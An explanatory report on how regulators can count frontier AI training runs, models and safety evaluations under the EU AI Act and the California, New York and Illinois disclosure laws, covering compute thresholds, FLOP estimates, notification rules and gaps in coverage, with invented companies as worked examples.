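# Counting Frontier AI Training Runs and Safety Evaluations for Compliance with Disclosure Rules

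## What has to be counted and why the total matters

Disclosure rules for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models to tell a public authority what they trained, what risks they tested for, and what went wrong afterwards. The European Union, China and some US states have such laws. Nearly everything the authority knows is self-report, information that a developer supplies about itself and nobody else has checked.

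Suppose a regulator holds 18 reports of large training runs for one year. If 20 reportable runs took place, developers reported 90% of them. If 30 took place, they reported 60%. The 18 reports are identical in both cases, and no amount of close reading will show the regulator which case it is in. The share it wants to know is the coverage:

Coverage = reportable items that developers reported ÷ all reportable items

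The regulator can count the numerator from its own files, but the denominator has to come from somewhere else. Before anyone can look for it, they have to decide what counts as one item, which is hard because it isn't obvious where one AI model ends and another begins.

### Training runs, models and versions

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer sets them by having the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later training, called post-training, adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The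 developer releases the model by letting customers or the public use it.

Many training runs never lead to a release. Training can become unstable, or the developer may lose confidence in the design and stop partway, or finish a model and shelve it because of its test results. These runs still use computing power and may leave usable weights. Whether they belong in the denominator depends on when the legal duty begins. An abandoned run might be covered if the duty starts during training, but not if it starts at release.

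A training run is one continuous process that sets or changes a model's weights, but "continuous" has to allow for interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training Meta's largest model, and a single chip failure could force a restart of the whole job. Someone counting job starts in the computer logs might find hundreds of "runs" where the engineers saw one. A restart from saved weights that continues the same plan should therefore count as part of the same run.

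Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder starts a pre-training run and abandons it. It starts again, finishes, fine-tunes the result and releases it as Alder 1. Some months later it trains the same model further with reinforcement learning and releases the result as Alder 1.5. It also pre-trains and fine-tunes a successor, which it shelves. Birch pre-trains one model, fine-tunes one copy for conversation and another for programming, and releases both.

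| What one counts | Total | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | Alder, Birch |
| Training runs | 9 | Four pre-training runs (one abandoned), four rounds of fine-tuning, one of reinforcement learning |
| Models, one per completed pre-training run | 3 | Alder 1 with 1.5, the shelved successor, Birch's model |
| Releases, with each model version separate | 4 | Alder 1, Alder 1.5, Birch's two |

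If the two companies file one report for each release, the regulator has four reports and 100% coverage. If the rule required one report per training run, the same four reports would give 44% coverage.

Counts for real developers show the same spread, depending on the unit chosen. Meta's Llama Team describes its work as three models, of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the overview in its paper lists ten releases, five base models and five fine-tuned ones. The largest model went through six rounds of post-training with two training steps in each, which adds at least twelve runs. The team had first trained a series of small models to work out how large the biggest one should be. It also trained versions that handle images, video and speech, which it had not released when the paper appeared.

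Rule-makers and researchers use different counting rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever the same company does to it afterwards, so Alder 1 and Alder 1.5 count as one. The Commission applies separate tests when a different company does the further training, so whether the same work adds a model to the count can depend on who does it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, counts notable models above a given size that involve a new training run. Either rule is workable, but a total counted under one can't be divided by a total counted under the other.

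### Evaluations

The word "evaluation" is ambiguous in the same way, and the numbers are larger. Suppose Alder obtains a test suite for hacking skills that contains 40 tasks, and gives each task to both Alder 1 and Alder 1.5 ten times, because a model may fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. Alder could truthfully report that it used one suite, that it carried out two evaluations, if an evaluation is a planned test of one model, or that it completed 800 evaluation runs, each of them one execution of one task by one model.

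The main results table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has 16 rows but 15 distinct benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), because MMLU appears twice with different instructions to the model. The table gives 48 scores across the three Llama sizes, each summarizing the answers to many questions. A reader can't tell from a table like this how many benchmarks the developer ran, because a developer that ran 60 and published the 15 it liked best would print a table of the same length as one that ran 15 and published them all.

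### Training compute

Most disclosure rules cover only training runs above a certain size, usually measured by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines this as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimals. Training compute is a total, not a speed. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion of these operations a second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

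Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For most language models a rule of thumb comes close:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes one token, it performs roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, adding another four. This total counts multiplication and addition separately. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts the pair as one operation, which would halve the answer.

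Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's three, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each running at around 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the training run would take about 67 days, which is consistent with a paper that describes a 54-day period as a snapshot of pre-training.

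That puts the model at nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The 70-billion-parameter model, if it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. So of the three models and ten releases, only one model exceeds the European threshold, and Meta released it in two forms.

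The rule-of-thumb formula can greatly overstate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates the compute of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. With 13 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the right figure because unused parameters require no arithmetic. An official who entered all 400 billion would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the developer had failed to report a model that is well below the threshold. The European Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on each token.

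### Why laws use compute thresholds

Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, which makes it hard to regulate those capabilities directly. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Compute also tends to rise with capability, and an outside party such as a cloud provider could in principle verify it. Because it tracks cost, a compute threshold spares small companies the paperwork. But Heim and Koessler stress that compute is a crude proxy for risk, which can help decide which models deserve a closer look but is poorly suited to deciding what safeguards they need. The proxy may be getting cruder, since Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability now depends increasingly on the computing a model does while in use, which no training threshold captures.

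Counting operations replaces a judgement with a number, but someone still has to judge which operations to add up. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they cited for a general-purpose model. Those figures are from 2024, and a developer that now uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning could far exceed them. The European Commission asks for a cumulative total that includes later training and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards. Its guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments that contribute only knowledge. A run slightly under 10^25 FLOP by one method can be slightly over it by the other, so the choice of method can change how many runs are in the denominator.

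### Three ways to get the count wrong

Some items never reach the regulator. Alder's shelved successor might be one, if the law covers unreleased models and nobody at Alder thought to file. Such omissions lower the numerator but leave the true denominator unchanged, so coverage falls. People usually mean this error when they talk about non-compliance.

A different error occurs when a developer knows about an item but classifies it as not reportable. The developer makes the first decision about whether a release is a new model or a version of an old one, and whether a run crossed the threshold. If a company has six reportable runs but decides that two don't qualify, it will report four and sincerely say that it has reported everything on its list. Its coverage is then 100% of its own list but only 67% of what the law requires. This can happen without dishonesty. The European Commission accepts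 compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and see no reason to file. Regulators that follow others' lead worry about this error less than they should, because coverage looks complete when a run is missing from both the number reported and the total.

Double counting can also inflate the total. Two partners in a joint project may each report the same run, or one company may file under an internal code name during training and under the product name at release. If 20 runs exist and two of the regulator's 18 reports are duplicates, the reports cover 16 runs, so coverage is 80% rather than 90%. Duplicates hide omissions because an office that expected 18 reports and received 18 has little reason to look for missing ones.

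### Correctness and completeness

A regulator that distrusts its 18 reports might send in auditors. They could compare the stated compute in each report with the developer's records, repeat some of the tests and confirm every line. This would check whether the reports are correct, but it would tell the regulator nothing new about an unreported nineteenth run, because the auditors started from the reports.

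In a completeness audit, the auditor has to start from evidence that a training run leaves whether or not anyone reports it, such as chip usage, a cloud provider's bill or a product on sale, and then look for the matching report. The audit is only as good as that evidence. An auditor who starts from products on sale will miss shelved models, and one who starts from the developer's own list inherits the developer's classification choices.

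*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed rules including the EU's AI Act and a US executive order since revoked, and found that all of them relied on compute figures from the developers themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate, that developers had disclosed the relevant runs, or that nobody had avoided a threshold by splitting up the training or building on an existing model. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's claim, which was only that outsiders could verify compute. But their natural candidate for the job, the cloud provider, can do it only when a developer rents its chips, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters.

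## The European Union's notification duty for large models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One of its chapters, which has applied since 2 August 2025, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office. Providers of the largest models must notify the Commission that those models exist, and these notifications are the closest thing the EU has to a count of frontier models.

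### Which models fall under the duty

Article 51 creates a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Comparing a model with the most advanced ones takes judgement, so Article 51(2) sets a compute threshold. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

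The model also has to be general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can meet both and still not be general-purpose, if all it does well is transcribe speech.

The presumption is narrower than the legal class. A model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as any in the world, which would give it high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition. But the European Commission, in its published answers to companies' questions, does not expect providers to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated them. A model can therefore belong to the class and be missing from the notifications without anyone breaking the rules as the Commission reads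 them.

This leaves a regulator with two possible denominators, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP or the number with high-impact capabilities. The law is about high-impact capabilities, but someone has to judge those case by case, whereas counting models above the compute threshold is mostly arithmetic. The two counts diverge as developers learn to get more capability out of less compute. The Commission can move the threshold in response, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

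It is less clear whether the duty covers models that never go on sale. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market, at least where that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects people's rights there. A developer that kept a very capable model in-house to help its own researchers could argue that it owed no notification. That argument would be weaker if the model also wrote the code for a product sold in the EU.

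### Two weeks, often starting before training does

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the provider to notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that the model will.

A provider usually knows that a model will cross the threshold before it does, because companies plan large training runs and reserve chips well ahead. Under the guidelines, the provider should therefore estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, and notify if later training will take it over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the compute that triggered it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25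 FLOP, and describes how it arrived at the number.

A recital to the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says early notice matters most for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance is harder to arrange once anyone can download the weights.

Early notification helps with the count because it can capture training runs that never lead to a release. In the previous section's example, Alder would have filed a notification for its shelved successor if the model was over the threshold and Alder had meant to sell it in Europe. But a notification may describe only a plan. Some of the notified models will be on sale, others will still be in training, and a few will have failed. The guidelines set out no procedure for withdrawing a notification when training fails, so the AI Office would have to track each model's status separately.

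Providers that were already training or planning a model covered by the duty on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had until about 16 August to notify. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing notification for one of them proves nothing before then.

### Arguing a model out, or designating it in

A provider may accept that its model is over the threshold but argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The provider sends its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The evidence would usually be measured or forecast benchmark scores showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

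In the Commission's view, a model that is dangerous without its filters still presents systemic risk, so safeguards don't help a provider argue against classification. They count later, when the provider has to show how it manages that risk. Arguing against classification does not suspend any of the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model stops being classified as a systemic-risk model on the day the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

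The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the guidelines state that this level will change. As the frontier advances, providers should therefore find it easier to argue that a model trained on 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the class, even if the threshold stays the same.

If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission may designate the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission may also designate a model it considers equivalent to the most advanced ones under the annex criteria, even if its compute is below the threshold. In that case the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and after six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

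So the number of notifications and the number of models in the class can differ:

Models in the class = notified models − models successfully argued out + models designated without a notification

The class has 19 known members, counting 20 notified models, minus two whose providers successfully argued against classification, plus one that the Commission designated. If the Commission designated that model because its provider had failed to notify, the designation is direct evidence of an omission, and counting such designations gives a minimum number of omissions. If the model was below the threshold, its provider was not required to notify.

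### What goes into the total

The Commission's cumulative compute total includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer builds a model by merging the weights of several earlier ones, the guidelines also count the compute behind all of them. They exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

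The exclusion most likely to affect the count concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". The compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher on 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and uses 6 × 10^24 to train a student on that data. The student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold even if the student is nearly as capable as the teacher. If the company had made the data publicly accessible, the 2 × 10^24 would not count either.

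Within the 30% margin, providers may choose their own estimation method. The guidelines describe the two that the previous section used, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on the hardware. One of the Commission's own examples of the hardware method is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 300 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission assumes 50% utilization, meaning that the chips reached half of that peak on average:

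200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The utilization figure there is an assumption, and halving it would halve the estimate. Developers have the real figure in their logs, but outsiders often have to guess it, which is one reason an outside count and an honest official count could disagree about a model near the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should record their assumptions and the uncertainty, which the AI Office can then check if it already knows about the model.

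### Several releases, one notification

Under the Commission's same-model rule, later training by the same provider does not count as a new model, so one notification can cover a whole product line. The rule applies from the large pre-training run onward and excludes any smaller experimental runs before it.

Cedar is another invented company. It plans to pre-train a model, do some fine-tuning and generate private synthetic data, using 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. That is under the threshold, so it releases Cedar 1 without notifying the Commission. Over the following year it keeps working on the same weights.

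| Release | Further training | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar 1 | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | None |
| Cedar 1.5 | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^25 | One, within two weeks of Cedar knowing that the total will pass 10^25 |
| Cedar 1.5 Lite | None; a compressed copy | About zero | 1.10 × 10^25 | None |
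| Cedar 2 | Much more reinforcement learning | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.62 × 10^25 | None |

The AI Office has only one notification for the four products that customers see. The notification gives a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which was correct when Cedar sent it but is now about a third too low. The later releases do not add notifications, but the law still requires Cedar to keep its technical documentation up to date and continue assessing the model's risks.

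Cedar owes no second notification for Cedar 2, even though it launched Cedar 2 as a "new model". It would owe one if it had pre-trained Cedar 2 from scratch with the same total compute. The two launches could look identical from the outside, so a journalist who found only one notification could easily suspect an omission where there was none, or miss a real one. The European Commission concedes that "non-public technical details" may be needed to tell whether a release is a new model.

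The age of the pre-training run also matters. If Cedar 1 had gone on the EU market in June 2025, Cedar 2 would still count as the same model when it came out in 2026, and Cedar could have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that the transitional period may still cover a release now.

The Commission sensibly justifies the rule by noting that developers change their models all the time and that nobody has yet found a good way to tell which changes matter. Counting pre-training runs at least gives companies a definite answer, but the count becomes less informative about the models on the market as more of their abilities come from later training. The Commission describes the rule as applying "for now", and its guidelines do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

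### When another company changes the model

The same-model rule does not apply when a different company modifies the model. That company may become the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new model is too, and its provider has to notify.

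Dogwood, a second invented company, trains Cedar 2 further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a third of Cedar 2's total (5.4 × 10^24), so Dogwood doesn't become a provider. But if Cedar hasn't disclosed its total and Dogwood has no other way to know or estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dogwood then exceeds the limit and must notify. The number of models in the EU's files can therefore depend on whether one company disclosed its compute total to another.

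There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and Dogwood adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But Dogwood added less than a third of the original model's compute, so it isn't the provider, and the original company didn't do the training that crossed the threshold. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither has to notify, and the Commission would have to discover the model and designate it.

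How much these rules matter depends on how often companies make such large changes to someone else's model. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and that it wrote the test with the future in mind. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear whether the modification is the customer's or the developer's. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

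### Model Reports and the Code of Practice

The AI Office learns from a notification that a model exists and roughly how much compute went into it. It learns about evaluations separately. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols and up-to-date tools. The evaluations must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article also covers risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

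Most large providers meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the systemic-risk class. A provider that has signed this chapter includes its evaluations in a Model Report for the AI Office. The European Commission also points to the chapter's passages on model autonomy and to a separate commitment on reporting serious incidents.

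A Model Report gives the AI Office more information than a notification does, but not a count of evaluations. Article 55 doesn't specify how many to run, and the provider has a large say in which tests belong in its risk assessment. An official who wanted the total would need the developer's internal records, as with a published table of benchmark scores.

Model Reports could still help with the count of models. The AI Office can expect a Model Report from any signatory that has notified it of a model and since put that model on sale. A Model Report without a matching notification would clearly indicate a filing problem. The comparison can't detect models for which the provider has filed neither document.

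Companies that did not sign the Code have the same legal duties as signatories and must show another adequate way of meeting them. They must report their measures to the AI Office, and the European Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. The Commission also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, including questions about modifications at any point in a model's life. Signatories get closer cooperation, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

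Whether a provider signs the Code makes no difference to notification. The Code is a way to comply with Articles 53 and 55, while the duty to notify comes from Article 52 and applies to every provider with a model over the threshold. A regulator also can't use the number of signatories as the number of models, since one signatory may have several models over the threshold and another may have none.

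### How the AI Office can look for omissions

The AI Office could not enforce any of this for the first year. It gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes on WSGR Data Advisor that the recent amendments known as the AI Omnibus did not change that date.

Of these powers, the request for information is probably the most useful for finding a model missing from the notifications. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, a deadline and a warning of fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission could ask a developer to list every large pre-training run since August 2025, with dates and estimated compute, and then compare the list with the developer's notifications. The first requests, in late August 2026, concerned matters such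 as security, outside evaluations and training-data summaries. A list of training runs would still be a self-report, though a false one would carry its own penalty.

If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. When it chooses experts, it considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

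These powers are strong, but they apply to models the Commission already knows about. An evaluation could show that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the leading ones and should be designated, but it would be a poor way to discover that the same company is training another. Evaluators who work inside a developer might have a better chance of noticing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models.

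Other leads must come from people outside the AI Office. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may deserve designation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that submissions are confidential.

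Each group can report only what it can see. Panel members can compare the capabilities of models they can test. A company that builds on someone else's model knows what it bought and how well it works, but probably not how much compute went into training it. An employee may know about a run that never produced a product, or about a disputed decision to call something an update. The whistleblower tool therefore looks like the most promising of these routes for unreleased models, but it depends on someone being willing to use it.

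The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, and a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Hiding a famous model on public sale from the Commission would be nearly impossible, and the fine makes it pointless to try. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a model that stays in-house or a training run just under the threshold, because discovery is less likely and the provider may have a reasonable argument that it had no duty to notify.

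Finding unreported models also takes staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports a parliamentary answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave shortly before the formal powers took effect. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Forty people can keep in touch with the small number of companies that train models at this scale. But the same unit also has to deal with the substance of what those companies send, and Virkkunen did not say in the answer how many of its staff, if any, look for models that nobody has reported.

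The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue doesn't suffice. These dialogues may well be the quickest way for the AI Office to learn about a planned training run. But much of what it learns about omissions will never become public, because a provider that forgot to notify can correct the mistake after a phone call.

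### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. A search found neither an official list nor an official figure for the number of notifications. In late October 2026, the Commission's page for the article did not link to a list.

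In its explanation of the August 2026 powers, the European Commission says that it has received information from providers and that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. It must have some idea of how many relevant providers there are to say "most", but it gives neither that number nor the number that have signed. Outside estimates of the number of large models, such as Epoch AI's, therefore cannot be compared with an official total.

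A list would let customers, rivals and former employees look for missing models, so the AI Office could check its completeness with little work of its own. Each entry would need to name the releases that belong to the model. If the only entry were "Cedar 1.5", readers would not know whether Cedar 2 was missing or counted as part of the same model.

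## Developer registration and release reports in California, New York and Illinois

The EU requires developers to notify it of large models, often before training begins. California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on reports that developers publish when they release a model. New York will also keep a register of companies rather than models. The states may therefore get a good count of large developers but know much less about how many models those developers have trained.

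### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, reports that the Illinois requirements are similar to California's but also include independent audits.

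New York's law has gone through several versions, and descriptions of the older ones are still easy to find. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed changes with lawmakers. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new text is now in New York's General Business Law.

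The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. California has the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Meta would have to train Llama 3.1 405B with about 6.2 × 10^25 more FLOP to bring it above the 10^26 threshold, which is more than the original training used.

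As in the EU, later training can take a model over the threshold. Elm, a hypothetical company, releases Elm 1 after 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training and Elm 2 after a further 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training on Elm 1, so only Elm 2 is a frontier model and needs a report.

The result changes if a different company does the later training. New York treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. Suppose a second company downloads Elm 2 and adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On a plain reading, it isn't a frontier developer, because its own share is too small and New York has no equivalent of the European one-third rule. Elm didn't make the new version, so neither company has to report on it.

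Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fir, another invented company, has raised billions from investors, had $40 million in revenue last year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a basic report when it deploys the model, and it must report serious incidents. It doesn't have to register, publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries of risk from internal use. If Fir's revenue rises to $900 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028.

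### The clause on distilled models

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the December 2025 version of the act would have counted a distilled "student" model as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar or equivalent to its teacher's and its compute cost more than $5 million. Other models would have had to cost more than $100 million in compute and also meet the 10^26 test to qualify. The rewrite removed the student-model clause, and the codified definitions do not replace it.

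Suppose Elm spends $20 million and 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a student that nearly matches Elm 2. The student would have been a frontier model under the December text, but it isn't one now if Elm trained it from fresh weights. If Elm instead cut down Elm 2's weights and trained those further, the student is arguably a modification of an earlier model, in which case the compute used for Elm 2 counts towards its total. The choice of starting weights could therefore determine whether a student exceeds the threshold, even when cost and abilities are the same.

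The old clause would have been hard to apply because someone would have had to judge whether two models were similar enough. Leaving it out makes counting easier, but the count then misses a kind of model that may be nearly as capable as those it includes.

### New York's register of developers

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part. Section 1428 of the law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets out what the statement must contain.

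| What the developer has to state | How it could help with a count |
|---|---|
| Its identity and every name it does business under | Shows when one company has registered twice |
| Its principal address and each New York office | Helps establish a connection with the state |
| If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5%, and those who did in the past five years; if publicly traded, anyone who owns at least 50% | Helps trace affiliates whose revenue counts towards the $500 million |
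| Names and details of three contacts | Gives officials someone to ask |

The list contains no models, training runs or compute totals. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. It must also renew the statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the statement never had to identify a model.

The statute requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. That wording probably lets DIGIT ask each developer for a list of its models over 10^26 FLOP, with dates and compute, without a new law.

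Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) dates the opening of New York's registration portal to 10 November 2026. A guide in the National Law Review describes three steps for a large developer: set up access to the portal, confirm that the person filing may act for the company, and submit the required disclosure information. The guide mentions no question about models or training runs. Unless DIGIT has added one to the form, the register lists only companies, and each has the same entry whether it has one frontier model or twelve.

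The list of registered developers that DIGIT has to publish should be a fairly complete count of companies. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a missing name would stand out. Registered companies also have a financial reason to point out a missing one, because they pay pro rata shares of DIGIT's costs for administering the law, and each share should shrink when another company joins. The harder cases are companies near the edge of the definition, such as a subsidiary whose parent has the revenue, or a developer that has never published its compute.

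A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus the assessments it owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger fines that apply when a developer fails to transmit a required document. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers.

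DIGIT is new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law, and more hires were expected in the following weeks and months.

### Reports that developers publish themselves

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results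 and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 requires the same kind of report in California.

These reports are harder to count than European notifications. Developers publish them on their own websites and don't have to file them with the state, so an official who wants a total has to collect them. The reports also don't have to state the training compute. The law lets developers include the required information in a system card, and they publish system cards for models of many sizes. Someone who finds 12 cards therefore can't tell how many of them the law required.

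The reports also would not give a count of evaluations, because a large developer only summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the document that describes how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

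The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification. Its framework must explain how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law sets no minimum. Suppose Elm releases Elm 2 and then three updates. One update improves the model's tone, another adds a month of training in programming, and another lets it work unsupervised for hours. Elm would publish one report for the four releases if its rule counts only new pre-training runs, but it might publish three if its rule counts any measurable gain in a dangerous skill. Both totals could be correct under the law, and adding Elm's reports to those of a company with a different rule would not produce a meaningful number.

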